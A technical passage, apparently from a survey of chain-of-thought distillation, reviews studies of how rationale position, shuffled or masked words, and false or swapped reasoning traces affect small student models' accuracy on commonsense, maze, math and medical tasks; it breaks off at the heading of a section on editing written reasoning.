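T5 could solve few of these problems before fine-tuning, so researchers compared one kind of training with another. Recent small models can already solve many problems before fine-tuning, and further training can make them worse. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training on rationales sometimes lowers accuracy, and that the size of the benefit depends on the task's difficulty.

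The gain also depends on the student. In the GSM8K experiments of Magister and colleagues, training on steps added less than 4 points for T5-Base and nearly 14 for T5 XXL. Distillation can also work badly when the teacher is much more capable than the student, which researchers call the "capacity gap". Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* by training Qwen2.5 students on solutions to 7,500 math problems. They compared long solutions, in which the teacher questioned and revised its work, with short ones. They also compared solutions from a teacher with 72 billion parameters with solutions from one with 3 billion. The table gives average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

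| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and larger ones with long solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues also found that the words whose probabilities changed most in training were mainly stylistic, such as "wait" and "But", which suggests that part of what students learn from long solutions is how the teacher writes.

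These comparisons leave out how well the students did before training. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) repeated the experiments with the same data and code and added that baseline. Most of the trained students scored below it. The difference between long and short solutions was therefore often in how much training on them lowered the students' scores. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may overwrite abilities the models already had.

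Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers were at least 30 points ahead of the students on average. Most students improved on these tasks, and the capacity gap was less consistent. When one teacher was much better than the other, its students usually did at least as well as the other's at every size, largely because the stronger teacher solved more problems and so supplied more training examples. Each result comes from a single run on about 100 test questions, so those for individual tasks are uncertain.

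Very small student models can pick up a teacher's style without its accuracy. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained three students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on math solutions from teachers adjusted to write at different lengths. The students' use of words like "wait" and "recheck" closely followed the teachers'. But in 41 of 54 combinations of teacher, student and setting, the student was less accurate than before training. Even students of the teachers that wrote the shortest solutions lost accuracy in six of nine cases.

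Shorter reasoning can also be worse when a model is answering. In *Knowledge Distillation from Large Reasoning Models to Compact Student Models* (2026), distillation raised accuracy on competition math problems by 4.76 points, with little variation over five runs. But accuracy fell from 69.43 percent when responses averaged 220 words to 41.9 percent when they averaged 31. The drop was largest on problems that required carrying numbers from one step to the next.

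When a student does improve, it may be getting more reliable at something it could already do. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) trained Qwen3 students with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters by having them write their own solutions and having a larger Qwen3 model score every word. Before training, each student attempted every test problem 32 or 48 times. After training, its accuracy in a single attempt never exceeded the share of problems it had solved at least once in those earlier attempts. At most an eighth of the gain came from problems it had never solved before.

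## Training on rationales that are moved, shuffled or cut

If students become more accurate because they learn the reasoning in their teacher's rationales, scrambling that reasoning before training should remove the gain. In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) moved the rationales, shuffled their words and deleted most of them, then measured the students' accuracy.

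The teacher was Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 7 billion parameters. The students were GPT-2 XL, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, with roughly 1 to 2 billion each. Unlike T5, these students process the question and output as one left-to-right text. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, OpenbookQA and QuaRel. One QuaRel question is whether (A) a nerd or (B) a bodybuilder could pitch a baseball faster. The teacher was given the correct answer and explained that bodybuilders are usually stronger, which could help them throw faster.

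The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-2 answered correctly after each kind of training.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 63.11 | 60.20 | 59.05 |
| Rationale before the answer | 67.20 | 69.71 | 66.27 |
| Rationale after the answer | 70.92 | 70.26 | 71.04 |
| Shuffled rationale before the answer | 34.56 | 41.64 | 32.88 |
| Shuffled rationale after the answer | 69.56 | 70.15 | 70.56 |
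| 15 key tokens after the answer | 71.30 | 74.86 | 71.26 |
| The same 15 tokens, shuffled | 71.24 | 74.99 | 71.47 |
| Words chosen by people, after the answer | not tested | not tested | 67.06 |
| 15 words similar to the answer, after it | 63.81 | 60.02 | 59.90 |
| Random guessing | 20 | 25 | 50 |

### Moving the rationale after the answer

In all nine combinations of student and dataset, rationales helped in both positions but helped more after the answer. Answer-first students gained an average of 8.3 points over answer-only training, and rationale-first students gained 5.0. Some differences are tiny (GPT-2's on OpenbookQA is about three questions out of 500), and Wadhwa and colleagues don't report how much scores varied between runs. Still, nine results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance.

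An answer-first student can stop as soon as it has answered, so its whole gain is a training effect.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, found much the same at about the same time. They trained GPT2-Large and T5-Large on GPT-3.5's rationales for 12 tasks. Answer-first students beat rationale-first students in 18 of the 24 comparisons, tied in two and lost in four, including both on GSM8K. On CommonsenseQA, GPT2-Large scored 52.66 percent with answers only, 34.97 with the rationale first and 56.42 with the answer first. Answer-first training improved on answer-only training less consistently, on ten tasks for GPT2-Large but only six for T5-Large.

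Chen, Zhou and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that small models often make minor errors in their rationales, which lead a rationale-first student to a wrong answer. That would explain the large drop on CommonsenseQA. The second is that an answer-first student that picks a wrong answer has to justify it with a strange rationale, which raises the loss and makes training concentrate on hard questions. This doesn't fit how the training works, because the student always sees the correct answer before the rationale and never has to justify its own mistake. The researchers did find a higher loss on questions the student got wrong, but that may be because rationales for hard questions are hard to predict.

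Later experiments mostly agree that training works better when the rationale comes after the answer. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 900 questions about videos. Accuracy rose strongly when the rationale followed the answer and fell when it came first. *Post-Reasoning* (Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2026) left the answer out of the loss and trained ten models with 4 to 70 billion parameters only on the justification that follows it. In 73 percent of 90 comparisons, the trained models were more accurate than the same models prompted to answer first and then justify the answer, although most gains were under two points. Training on words that come after an answer can therefore improve the answer. But Sin and colleagues also cite two studies of vision tasks in which answer-first training did worse than training without reasoning.

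### Shuffling and masking the words

Wadhwa and colleagues next jumbled the words within each rationale. The one about the bodybuilder became "Baseball a faster throw to ability greater a into translate" and so on. When the jumbled text came after the answer, students lost an average of only 1.2 of the 8.3 points they had gained. All nine scores fell slightly, so word order probably contributes a little.

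When the jumbled text came before the answer, GPT-2's accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 67.20 to 34.56 percent, and every student model did far worse than when trained without rationales.

Masking gave a similar result. The researchers replaced between 10 and 90 percent of each rationale's tokens, chosen at random, with a mask symbol. Masking up to about 20 percent did little harm, whether the rationale came before or after the answer. Beyond 40 percent, rationale-first students got worse quickly, and at 60 percent they fell below the answer-only students. Answer-first students kept some of their gain until more than 60 percent of the rationale was masked, then dropped back to the answer-only level.

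### Which words produce the gain

If most of a rationale is dispensable, a few of its words might be enough. To find them, Wadhwa and colleagues used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input token contributes to an output. The method moves in small steps from a neutral input, such as vectors of zeros, to the real one. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token's vector, then averages these sensitivities and multiplies them by the total change in the vector. The researchers applied this to a rationale-first GPT-2 and kept the 15 tokens, out of an average of 36.3, that contributed most to its answer.

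For the baseball question, the tokens included "body", "builders", "strength", "throw" and "faster". Answer-first students trained on such lists did better than students trained on full rationales in seven of nine cases, and less than a point worse in the other two. Shuffling the lists made almost no difference.

The method of selecting tokens may not matter much. Student models still gained from rationales with 60 percent of their tokens masked at random, which also leaves about 15 tokens in a rationale of average length. Wadhwa and colleagues didn't train on 15 random tokens without the masks, which a fair comparison would require.

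They also paid people to mark the words needed to answer about 2,000 QuaRel questions. Training on these words raised GPT-2's accuracy by 8.0 points, compared with 12.0 for full rationales. The other two student models gained about 1.5 points from the marked words and more than 4.5 from full rationales. People may have done worse than the gradient method partly because they marked fewer words, covering only 59 percent of the tokens it had picked.

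The most informative comparison replaced each rationale with the 15 words closest to the answer according to Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors and places those that appear in similar contexts near each other. This gave the student extra text to learn that was related to the answer but had no particular connection to the question. On average, training on these words changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so on these datasets, more training text and a second writing task are not enough to explain the gain.

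The remaining explanations are that rationales supply missing facts or give a richer signal about how the question relates to the answer. Even in random order, the words "bodybuilders", "strength", "throw" and "faster" can teach a student model that strong people throw faster. Shuffling destroys the order of the argument but keeps most of its information, so the student loses little on a question that needs only one such link.

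Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization Through Reasoning*, found that coherent text mattered more. They trained Mistral-7B to rate how natural conversations sound, with and without explanations of the ratings. Averaged over seven test sets, real explanations reduced the squared error by 31 percent. Words drawn at random from all the explanations reduced it by 14 percent, and random dictionary words by 6 percent. Nearly half the gain therefore came from words with no special connection to the conversation being rated, which suggests that regularization helped on this task. The rest could come from the order of the words or from what they conveyed about the particular conversation, since the random words lacked both.

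### Filler tokens and confidence at each layer

A rationale-first student does more computation before it answers, because it processes every token of the rationale first. To test whether this alone helps, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write a fixed number of meaningless tokens before each answer. Accuracy rose up to about 11 tokens, then leveled off and eventually declined. It never matched the accuracy of a student trained on rationales. Extra computation might account for part of the rationale-first gain, but it can't explain the answer-first gain, since an answer-first student writes nothing before its answer.

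The researchers also measured how early in GPT-2's 48 layers the correct answer became likely. They used a tuned lens, a small trained component that converts a layer's internal state into probabilities for the next token, as if the model stopped there. They included only questions that the answer-only, rationale-first and answer-first students all got right. In 80 percent of these cases, the answer-first student gave the correct answer a probability above 0.6 from layer 32 onward. The rationale-first student reached that level at layer 39 and the answer-only student at layer 44.

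This suggests that training on rationales changed how the student reaches its answer, and didn't only teach it to write explanations. It doesn't show that the student reasons, because a student that had learned to associate "bodybuilder" with "pitch faster" could also settle on an answer early. Shah and colleagues found a nearly opposite pattern in Mistral-7B. Their explanation-trained models spread their predictions over more options in layers 26 to 31 and usually didn't become more confident than the answer-only models until layer 32, the last. They interpret this as more thorough deliberation. They measured the spread over all tokens, while the other group measured the probability of the correct answer. But both kinds of student had become more accurate, so neither early nor late confidence is a reliable sign of reasoning.

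### Why shuffled text breaks rationale-first students

The results suggest that answer-first students don't need coherent reasoning to improve, but that rationale-first students' answers depend heavily on the text they write. The evidence for that dependence is weaker than the size of the collapse makes it seem.

Each kind of training produced a different student, so the collapse reflects the effect of training and doesn't measure how much a student depends on the rationale's text. The students trained on shuffled rationales placed before the answer also had to write their own jumbled text when tested. Thirty-six different words can appear in about 4 × 10⁴¹ orders, so training can't teach a student which word comes next, and its output can easily go wrong. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this with heavy masking, where students often wrote mask symbols until they reached the length limit.

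The QuaRel scores also indicate that much of the collapse was probably a failure to answer at all. Guessing would give 50 percent, but the students trained with shuffled rationales placed before the answers scored 32.88, 45.28 and, for Gemma-2B, 20.52. Unless Gemma-2B systematically preferred wrong answers, it can't have given a usable answer to more than about 41 percent of the questions.

Models may have less trouble reading jumbled text than writing it. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found that shuffling the lines of large models' reasoning on competition math lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Shuffling may hurt small students more. One could test this by giving a student trained on shuffled rationales a ready-made one from the teacher and asking only for the answer.

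All six worked examples that Wadhwa and colleagues wrote for the teacher's prompts begin with a phrase such as "The answer is B because", and so does the rationale about the bodybuilder. A rationale-first student that copies this style states its answer in the fourth word, before any reason. Moving the rationale may therefore have changed the order of answering and reasoning much less than the labels "before" and "after" imply.

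Showing the teacher the answer can also make its reasoning worse to learn from. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3-8B on its own correct solutions to 935 math problems. The model scored 95.1 percent on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when trained on solutions it had written without seeing the answer, but 78.9 percent when trained on solutions it had written after seeing it. Most of the harm came from solutions that stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. But Lee and colleagues found no such drop on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, so this effect may have mattered little for the datasets Wadhwa and colleagues used.

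There is some direct evidence that distillation can make a rationale-first student less committed to an answer before it writes. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) used four-option medical questions to measure the probability a model gave its eventual answer before it wrote anything. Distillation lowered the average from 0.75 to 0.64. The written reasoning can therefore affect the answer more, although 0.64 is still far above the 0.25 of a model with no preference.

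### Problems that need several steps

The commonsense questions rarely need more than one or two inferences. The order of the reasoning matters much more on longer problems. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long responses to math problems, each with exploratory reasoning followed by a clean final solution. They split the reasoning into steps and shuffled or deleted them, but left the final solution unchanged. The table shows average accuracy on four math benchmarks.

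| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Intact solutions | 66.3 |
| All reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All reasoning steps deleted | 49.5 |

Shuffling the steps removed the entire gain. This is better evidence than GPT-2's collapse because each step was still readable, and the student performed about as well as it had at the start instead of much worse. Its gain from the intact solutions must have depended on how one step led to the next.

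Putting conclusions first should also work badly on such problems, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes exploiting this limit by rewriting traces to put each conclusion before its working. People can still follow the rewritten traces, but they should be harder for a student model to learn from. The GSM8K losses that Chen, Zhou and colleagues found for answer-first students fit this account only weakly, because none of their student models solved even 8 percent of those problems.

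### Whether the result extends to two-task students

Two-task students, like answer-first students, answer without reading a rationale, so they could probably also gain from jumbled rationales on commonsense questions. No one appears to have tested this.

Answer-first training connects the answer and rationale tasks more closely than two-task training does. When an answer-first GPT-2 writes its rationale, it uses the same internal states that it used to produce the answer, and the rationale loss directly changes how those states are computed. A two-task T5 can process the question differently under each prefix, which may make two-task training less effective. Chen, Zhou and colleagues compared the formats on four tasks with two student models each, and answer-first training did better in six of the eight cases, by 0.7 to 6.7 points.

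In a simple experiment, a researcher would shuffle the words in each [rationale] target, leave the [label] targets unchanged, and compare the student's accuracy with that of students trained on intact rationales and on answers only. On CommonsenseQA, the student would probably keep much of the gain from rationales, since GPT-NeoX's rationales helped Hsieh and colleagues' students there almost as much as PaLM's did. Arithmetic is harder to predict. Shuffling "Area = length × width" still leaves "area", "length", "width" and a multiplication sign, which may be all a student needs to learn that carpet questions require multiplication.

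## Training on wrong or irrelevant reasoning

Shuffling a rationale's words leaves most of its information in place. A harsher test is to train the student on reasoning that is false or belongs to a different question, still paired with the right answer. Any gain must then come from something other than the truth of the reasoning.

### False traces for questions about a text

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, built such traces by rule. Questions in CoTemp QA, one of their datasets, list dated facts about a person and ask what else was true at the same time. One asks who employed Morus Hasratyan while he was at Haigazian University, from 1965 to 1966. The correct trace gives the time relation ("during") and the fact that answers the question, that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. A false trace gives another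 relation and an irrelevant fact, such as a job he left in 1960. Both traces are followed by the right answer. Because the traces follow a fixed pattern, a program can also check each step a trained student writes.

The other two datasets were MARCO, which pairs real search queries with long web passages, and bAbI, which tests simple deduction on short artificial stories. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

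| Student and dataset | Answers only | Correct traces | False traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.33 | 52.88 | 63.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.65 | 39.55 | 45.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.88 | 82.02 | 79.30 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI | 97.9 | 94.41 | 95.21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.41 | 86.17 |

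Students trained on false traces did better than those trained on correct ones in three of the seven rows, by as much as 11 points. They did worse in the other four, including the one with the largest student. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that students learn the structure of a trace and ignore its meaning.

The answer-only results make this hard to conclude. Correct traces beat answer-only training only on MARCO, and for Llama only by 0.3 points. If correct reasoning doesn't help on a task, the small harm from false reasoning there isn't evidence about tasks where reasoning does help. Most CoTemp questions need a single lookup, which a model can do by comparing dates without writing a trace. The one large gain, Qwen's on MARCO, may not come from reasoning. The smaller Llama model scored 33.4 percent there with answer-only training, so Qwen's 3.4 percent looks more like a failure to produce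 answers in an acceptable form than a failure to reason.

The students trained on false traces also didn't reliably write false ones. On CoTemp QA, they quoted the right fact 57 percent (Qwen), 74 percent (the small Llama) and 75 percent (the large Llama) of the time. On MARCO, they quoted it more often than the students trained on correct traces did: 52.5 versus 40.6 percent for Qwen, and 43.9 versus 21.4 percent for Llama. Students that had seen only wrong facts should not do this, so perhaps some of the "wrong" facts were relevant after all, or the scoring gave credit for partial matches. The false-trace students never retrieved the right facts on bAbI, the only dataset where this happened. Out of 376 questions there, Qwen answered three more correctly than it did with correct traces, and Llama answered about 31 fewer.

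Bhambri and colleagues also used a chi-squared test to check whether correct traces and correct answers tend to occur together in the students trained on false traces. The values for the two students were 0.34 and 2.93, both below the significance threshold of 3.841, and the researchers concluded that traces and answers are independent. But a value below the threshold only means that the test didn't detect a relationship. If there were none, a value of 2.93 or more would occur only about 9 percent of the time. Students trained on false traces also write few fully correct ones, which makes a relationship hard to detect. The test leaves out the students trained on correct traces, for which relying on traces would be more useful.

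The bAbI results for correct-trace training provide better evidence. The student gave the right answer after a faulty trace on 71.54 percent of questions and after a correct trace on only 22.61 percent. Most of its right answers therefore can't have followed from the trace as written. Again, the student could do this task almost perfectly without a trace.

The rule-built traces may also be a poor example of useful reasoning. Bhambri and colleagues trained four student models on the much longer traces that DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote for CoTemp QA. These traces gave the highest accuracy for every student except Qwen3-8B, while the rule-built correct traces gave the lowest. But the 25 participants who rated R1's traces found them the hardest to follow, and those who rated the rule-built traces found them the easiest.

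### Traces from another maze

In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained a 380-million-parameter model from random weights, to avoid using one that could already do the task. The task was to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that explores cells in order of the distance traveled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. Each trace lists the cells the algorithm considers and the cells it finishes with, along with these distances, and is followed by the path.

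For the "swapped" training set, the researchers gave each maze the trace of a different maze but kept the correct path for the original maze. They trained on 500,000 examples and tested on 1,000 mazes of each kind. They later repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, an already trained model, using 50,000 examples and traces in English. The table shows the percentage of valid paths.

| Model, training mazes → test mazes | Path only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
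|---|---|---|---|
| New model, no loops → no loops | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| New model, no loops → long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| New model, no loops → caves | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |
| New model, random walls → random walls | not reported | 56.2 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, no loops → no loops | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, no loops → long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, no loops → caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

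Unlike the CoTemp traces, these made a large difference to the new model. Irrelevant traces helped about as much as correct ones, and on mazes with random walls they helped far more. That gap shrank but remained when the researchers started from different random weights (86.8 percent with irrelevant traces, compared with 64.9 percent with correct ones). The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was given, so it can't have found its paths by carrying out A* in writing.

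Valmeekam and colleagues also swapped only some of the traces in a smaller training set. Accuracy was lowest for these mixtures, at 64.7 percent with a quarter of the traces swapped, 61.8 percent with half and 60.0 percent with three quarters, but it recovered when all of them were swapped. They concluded that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones.

However, a swapped trace still records a real search of a real maze, so it shows which cells are neighbors, how costs add up and how a search moves toward a goal. A model that starts from random weights has to learn all this during training. The trace also gives the model thousands of tokens of extra computation before it answers. Qwen3-8B, which had less to learn, gained nothing from swapped traces on the first three kinds of test maze. On mazes with long corridors, correct traces raised its accuracy by 21 points, while swapped ones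 lowered it slightly. Valmeekam and colleagues describe the Qwen results as largely consistent with their main findings, but in this case the content of the trace clearly mattered.

### What a student learns from an irrelevant trace

The answer part of the training loss is

−log p(answer | question, trace)

If the trace comes from another maze, it contains no information about the right path, so the student gets the lowest loss by ignoring the trace, making p(answer | question, trace) equal to p(answer | question). If the trace is correct, the easiest way to lower the loss is to read the path off it. The student will then tend to read paths off its own traces too, including the faulty ones.

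A student trained on swapped traces may therefore do better because it has learned not to use them. Across the five kinds of test maze, the model trained on correct traces for loop-free mazes produced malformed traces 36 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for its counterpart trained on swapped traces. When the correct-trace model found a valid path through a familiar maze, its trace was also valid 97.7 percent of the time. This would be expected if the model relied on its traces, though the maze's difficulty could also affect both the path and the trace. Either way, the swapped-trace model's success is not evidence that the correct-trace model ignores its traces.

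The link between trace and answer weakens on unfamiliar problems. A model trained on searches of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens found paths for only 16.2 percent of mazes that needed searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and barely half of those paths came with a valid trace. Reinforcement learning, which here rewarded only correct paths, can also weaken the link. For the model trained on correct traces for mazes with random walls, it raised accuracy from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, while the share of correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

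These studies are the main evidence in *Position* (2026), where Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues urge researchers to stop describing the text a model writes before its answer as "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that this text helps the model. Their objection is to treating it as a window onto how the model reached its answer, since people may then trust wrong answers. They suggest thinking of it as an addition A to the task prompt T that makes a solution more likely:

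P(solution | T + A) > P(solution | T)

This inequality doesn't require A to mean anything to a person, but a meaningful A can satisfy it too. For example, a list of correct intermediate results would make a solution more likely. The maze results support the claims that a trace can help without being valid and that a correct answer doesn't guarantee a valid trace, but not the broader claim that meaning is irrelevant whenever a trace helps.

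### Longer calculations

Some of the same researchers later found a task where swapped traces stop working. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems about quantities that depend on one another. In one problem, the model must find the number of organs in a salt marsh from facts about its manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so every answer is a number from 0 to 22, and always answering 0 would score about 15 percent. The training problems had up to 15 operations.

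| Operations needed | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 (average) | 100.0 | 81.7 |
| 15 | 98.8 | 19.9 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 17.4 |

The swapped-trace model's accuracy averaged 81.7 percent but fell steeply as problems got longer. The model solved nearly every problem of up to four operations, but only 30 percent of those with eleven. It could apparently do short calculations internally. For longer ones it needed to write out intermediate results, and it had learned to write results from another problem instead.

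This may also explain why swapped traces did so well on mazes. The answer to a maze is a path of many cells, which the model can work out one move at a time as it writes. An iGSM answer is a single number, so the model has to do all the work before writing it.

An invalid trace can still contain useful reasoning. When Puduppully and colleagues lightly shuffled the training traces, the model never wrote a trace that passed their checker, yet it solved 60.1 percent of the 23-operation problems, about as many as the model trained on clean traces. Heavier shuffling reduced this to 27.8 percent. The model trained on swapped traces also wrote no valid traces, but only the model trained on lightly shuffled traces seems to get intermediate results from its traces.

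Results on ordinary math problems are similar. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, inserted realistic mistakes into GSM8K solutions and carried each mistake through the later steps. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on these solutions and gave it two attempts at each test problem. Average accuracy fell from 43.61 percent with clean data to 13.80 percent when every example was corrupted. Two thirds of the corrupted training sets also had wrong final answers, so the average doesn't isolate the effect of wrong reasoning.

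Reinforcement learning on the original problems then brought accuracy back to about 60 percent, whatever the student had been trained on first. A model first trained on just eight examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reached 69.30 percent after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.71 percent for one first trained on the correct GSM8K solutions. Misra and colleagues concluded that the first stage mainly teaches the layout of a solution and that the model finds the reasoning during reinforcement learning.

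A capable student may likewise need only the form of the reasoning. Li, Cao and colleagues found that training a 32-billion-parameter student on incorrect solutions made little difference, but shuffling the order of the steps eliminated its whole gain. The student probably knew the arithmetic already and was learning how to organize a long solution. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong final answers can be better training data than correct human-written ones, possibly because they are closer to what the student would write itself. These solutions may also be correct in most of their steps.

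Training on correct reasoning is not enough either. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) trained models to find shortest paths using two kinds of valid trace. Only models trained on the less efficient kind, which was about 75 percent longer, solved new graphs reliably. The next steps in those traces were easier for the model to predict. If correct traces do no better than wrong ones, the correct traces may be too hard to learn.

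### Solutions written toward a known answer

Training on reasoning can also lower a model's accuracy when the reasoning addresses the right problem and reaches the right answer. Lee and colleagues showed Qwen3-8B the answer while it wrote its own training solutions, and training on those solutions lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 by 16.2 points. To find the cause, they trained the model on several versions of the data. The table shows its accuracy after training on each version.

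| Training solutions | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2 |
| Written without seeing the answer | 95.1 |
| The same, cut to the length of the answer-shown solutions | 95.0 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to reason toward it | 78.9 |
| Answer shown, with an instruction to derive it first | 90.7 |
| Answer shown, with two more neutral instructions | 93.7 and 94.3 |
| Answer-shown solutions that state it in the first fifth | 64.2 |
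| Answer-shown solutions that state it later or never | 86.2 |
| The early ones, with the line that first states the answer removed | 88.8 |

The same model wrote all the solutions to the same problems, and the researchers applied the same filter for correct answers, so differences in the teacher or the problems can't explain the main gap. Solutions written with the answer shown tended to be shorter, but cutting the others to the same length did almost no harm. Most of the loss disappeared when the researchers changed the instruction, so seeing the answer wasn't the main problem either.

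Models might state the answer sooner on easy problems, which would confound the comparison of early and late statements. To check this, Lee and colleagues divided the solutions written without the answer into the same two groups of problems and trained students on each. These students scored 94.0 and 94.8 percent, so the choice of problems did not explain the loss. Removing one line from each early solution, typically about 1.4 percent of its text, recovered 24.6 of the 29.8 points lost.

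The loss also grew with difficulty, as one would expect if it came from damaged reasoning. It was zero on the easiest MATH-500 problems, about 20 points on the hardest two levels and 27.2 points on the harder AIME competition problems. Some of the loss came from running out of space before giving an answer, which happened on 7.4 percent of MATH-500 problems for the student trained on answer-shown solutions and 0.4 percent for the other student.

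The effect is less certain for small students. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on the larger model's solutions three times. Showing the answer led to a loss of 16.8 points in one run, a gain of 0.2 points in another and a loss of 4.0 points in the third.

### Better answers with more false steps

A student model can also write worse reasoning after training on mostly correct reasoning. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* examined this in Qwen3-8B after it was trained on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. DeepSeek-V3.2 is a much larger model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 72.9 to 76.3 percent, and the accuracy of its most common answer across 64 attempts rose from 74.7 to 84.1 percent.

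Another language model, Kimi-K2.6, then checked the student's written steps one at a time for factual errors, ignoring tone and confidence. The share of steps with an error rose from 30.6 percent before training to 50.3 percent after. The teacher's rate on the same questions was 17.3 percent. In one example, the student chose the right option both before and after training, but the trained version confused a reduced ability to dilute urine with a reduced ability to concentrate it.

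Automated judges can be wrong, so two clinical experts independently labeled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them. Each found that the error rate rose by about 13 points. The experts agreed on 81.6 percent of steps, so the exact error rates are uncertain, but the direction of the change is fairly certain. The error rate also rose, from 22.1 to 37.5 percent, on the 784 questions that the student got right both before and after training.

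Some of the damage came from solutions the teacher wrote to reach an answer it had been given. These made up only 4.3 percent of the training solutions, but removing them reduced the increase by about a quarter.

Training turned a wrong 64-answer vote into a right one on 159 questions, and on 123 of those the right option had already been the student's second choice. A small shift in preference is enough to move a second choice to first, even if the student gets no more of its medical facts right. Many false steps may also have no effect on the answer, such as a mistake about an option the student was going to reject anyway. The audit checked only whether the steps were true, so it doesn't show whether the student used them.

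The pattern did not hold in every case. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the error rate fell slightly, from 9.2 to 8.6 percent. For Mistral-7B, which was weaker at medicine to begin with, accuracy rose from 48.6 to 67.6 percent and step errors fell from 56.5 to 49.1 percent. The researchers think the risk is greatest when a short answer leaves most of a long explanation unchecked and the student model is good enough to copy an expert's manner without having the expert's knowledge.

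### What could reconcile the results

The training loss explains why an irrelevant trace can do less harm than a relevant one that gives the answer too soon. A student learns to ignore swapped traces because they don't help it predict the answer, but it learns to follow an answer stated early in a solution because that answer is always right in the training data. On a new problem, the early answer is only a guess, but the student may still follow it. Lee and colleagues' student stated its final answer early in 74.2 percent of its wrong solutions and 44.7 percent of its right ones. This explanation predicts such a difference, though harder problems could produce part of it.

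The other differences concern how much the student needs the trace. A model that can answer in one step, as on most CoTemp questions and the shortest iGSM problems, loses little accuracy when its trace is false, but a model that needs the trace to hold intermediate results loses almost all of it. The starting accuracy also matters. A maze model that scores 10 percent without traces can gain a lot from any text about mazes, while Qwen3-8B began at 95.2 percent on MATH-500 and had little room to improve.

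One experiment could test these explanations together by training copies of the same pretrained model on iGSM problems in four ways: with answers only, correct traces, swapped traces, or correct traces that state the answer first. All four copies should do about equally well on problems of two or three operations, but only the one trained on ordinary correct traces should still do well at fifteen.

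False rationales could affect a two-task student's answers only through the weights that its two tasks share, so they could be used to test whether the tasks share computation. A researcher could train the student under [rationale] to write that pears are denser than water, leave pears out of the [label] examples, and then ask under [label] whether a pear would sink. If the answer changed to yes while answers about other fruit stayed the same, the two tasks would probably be using the same stored fact.

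## Editing the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes

To test whether a trained student's answer depends on the reasoning it writes, an experimenter edits that reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training on false or shuffled rationales instead tests how the rationales affect what a student learns. The editing test works only for students that write their reasoning before they answer, such as those trained to give the rationale first and small models distilled from reasoning models.

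### Four kinds of edit

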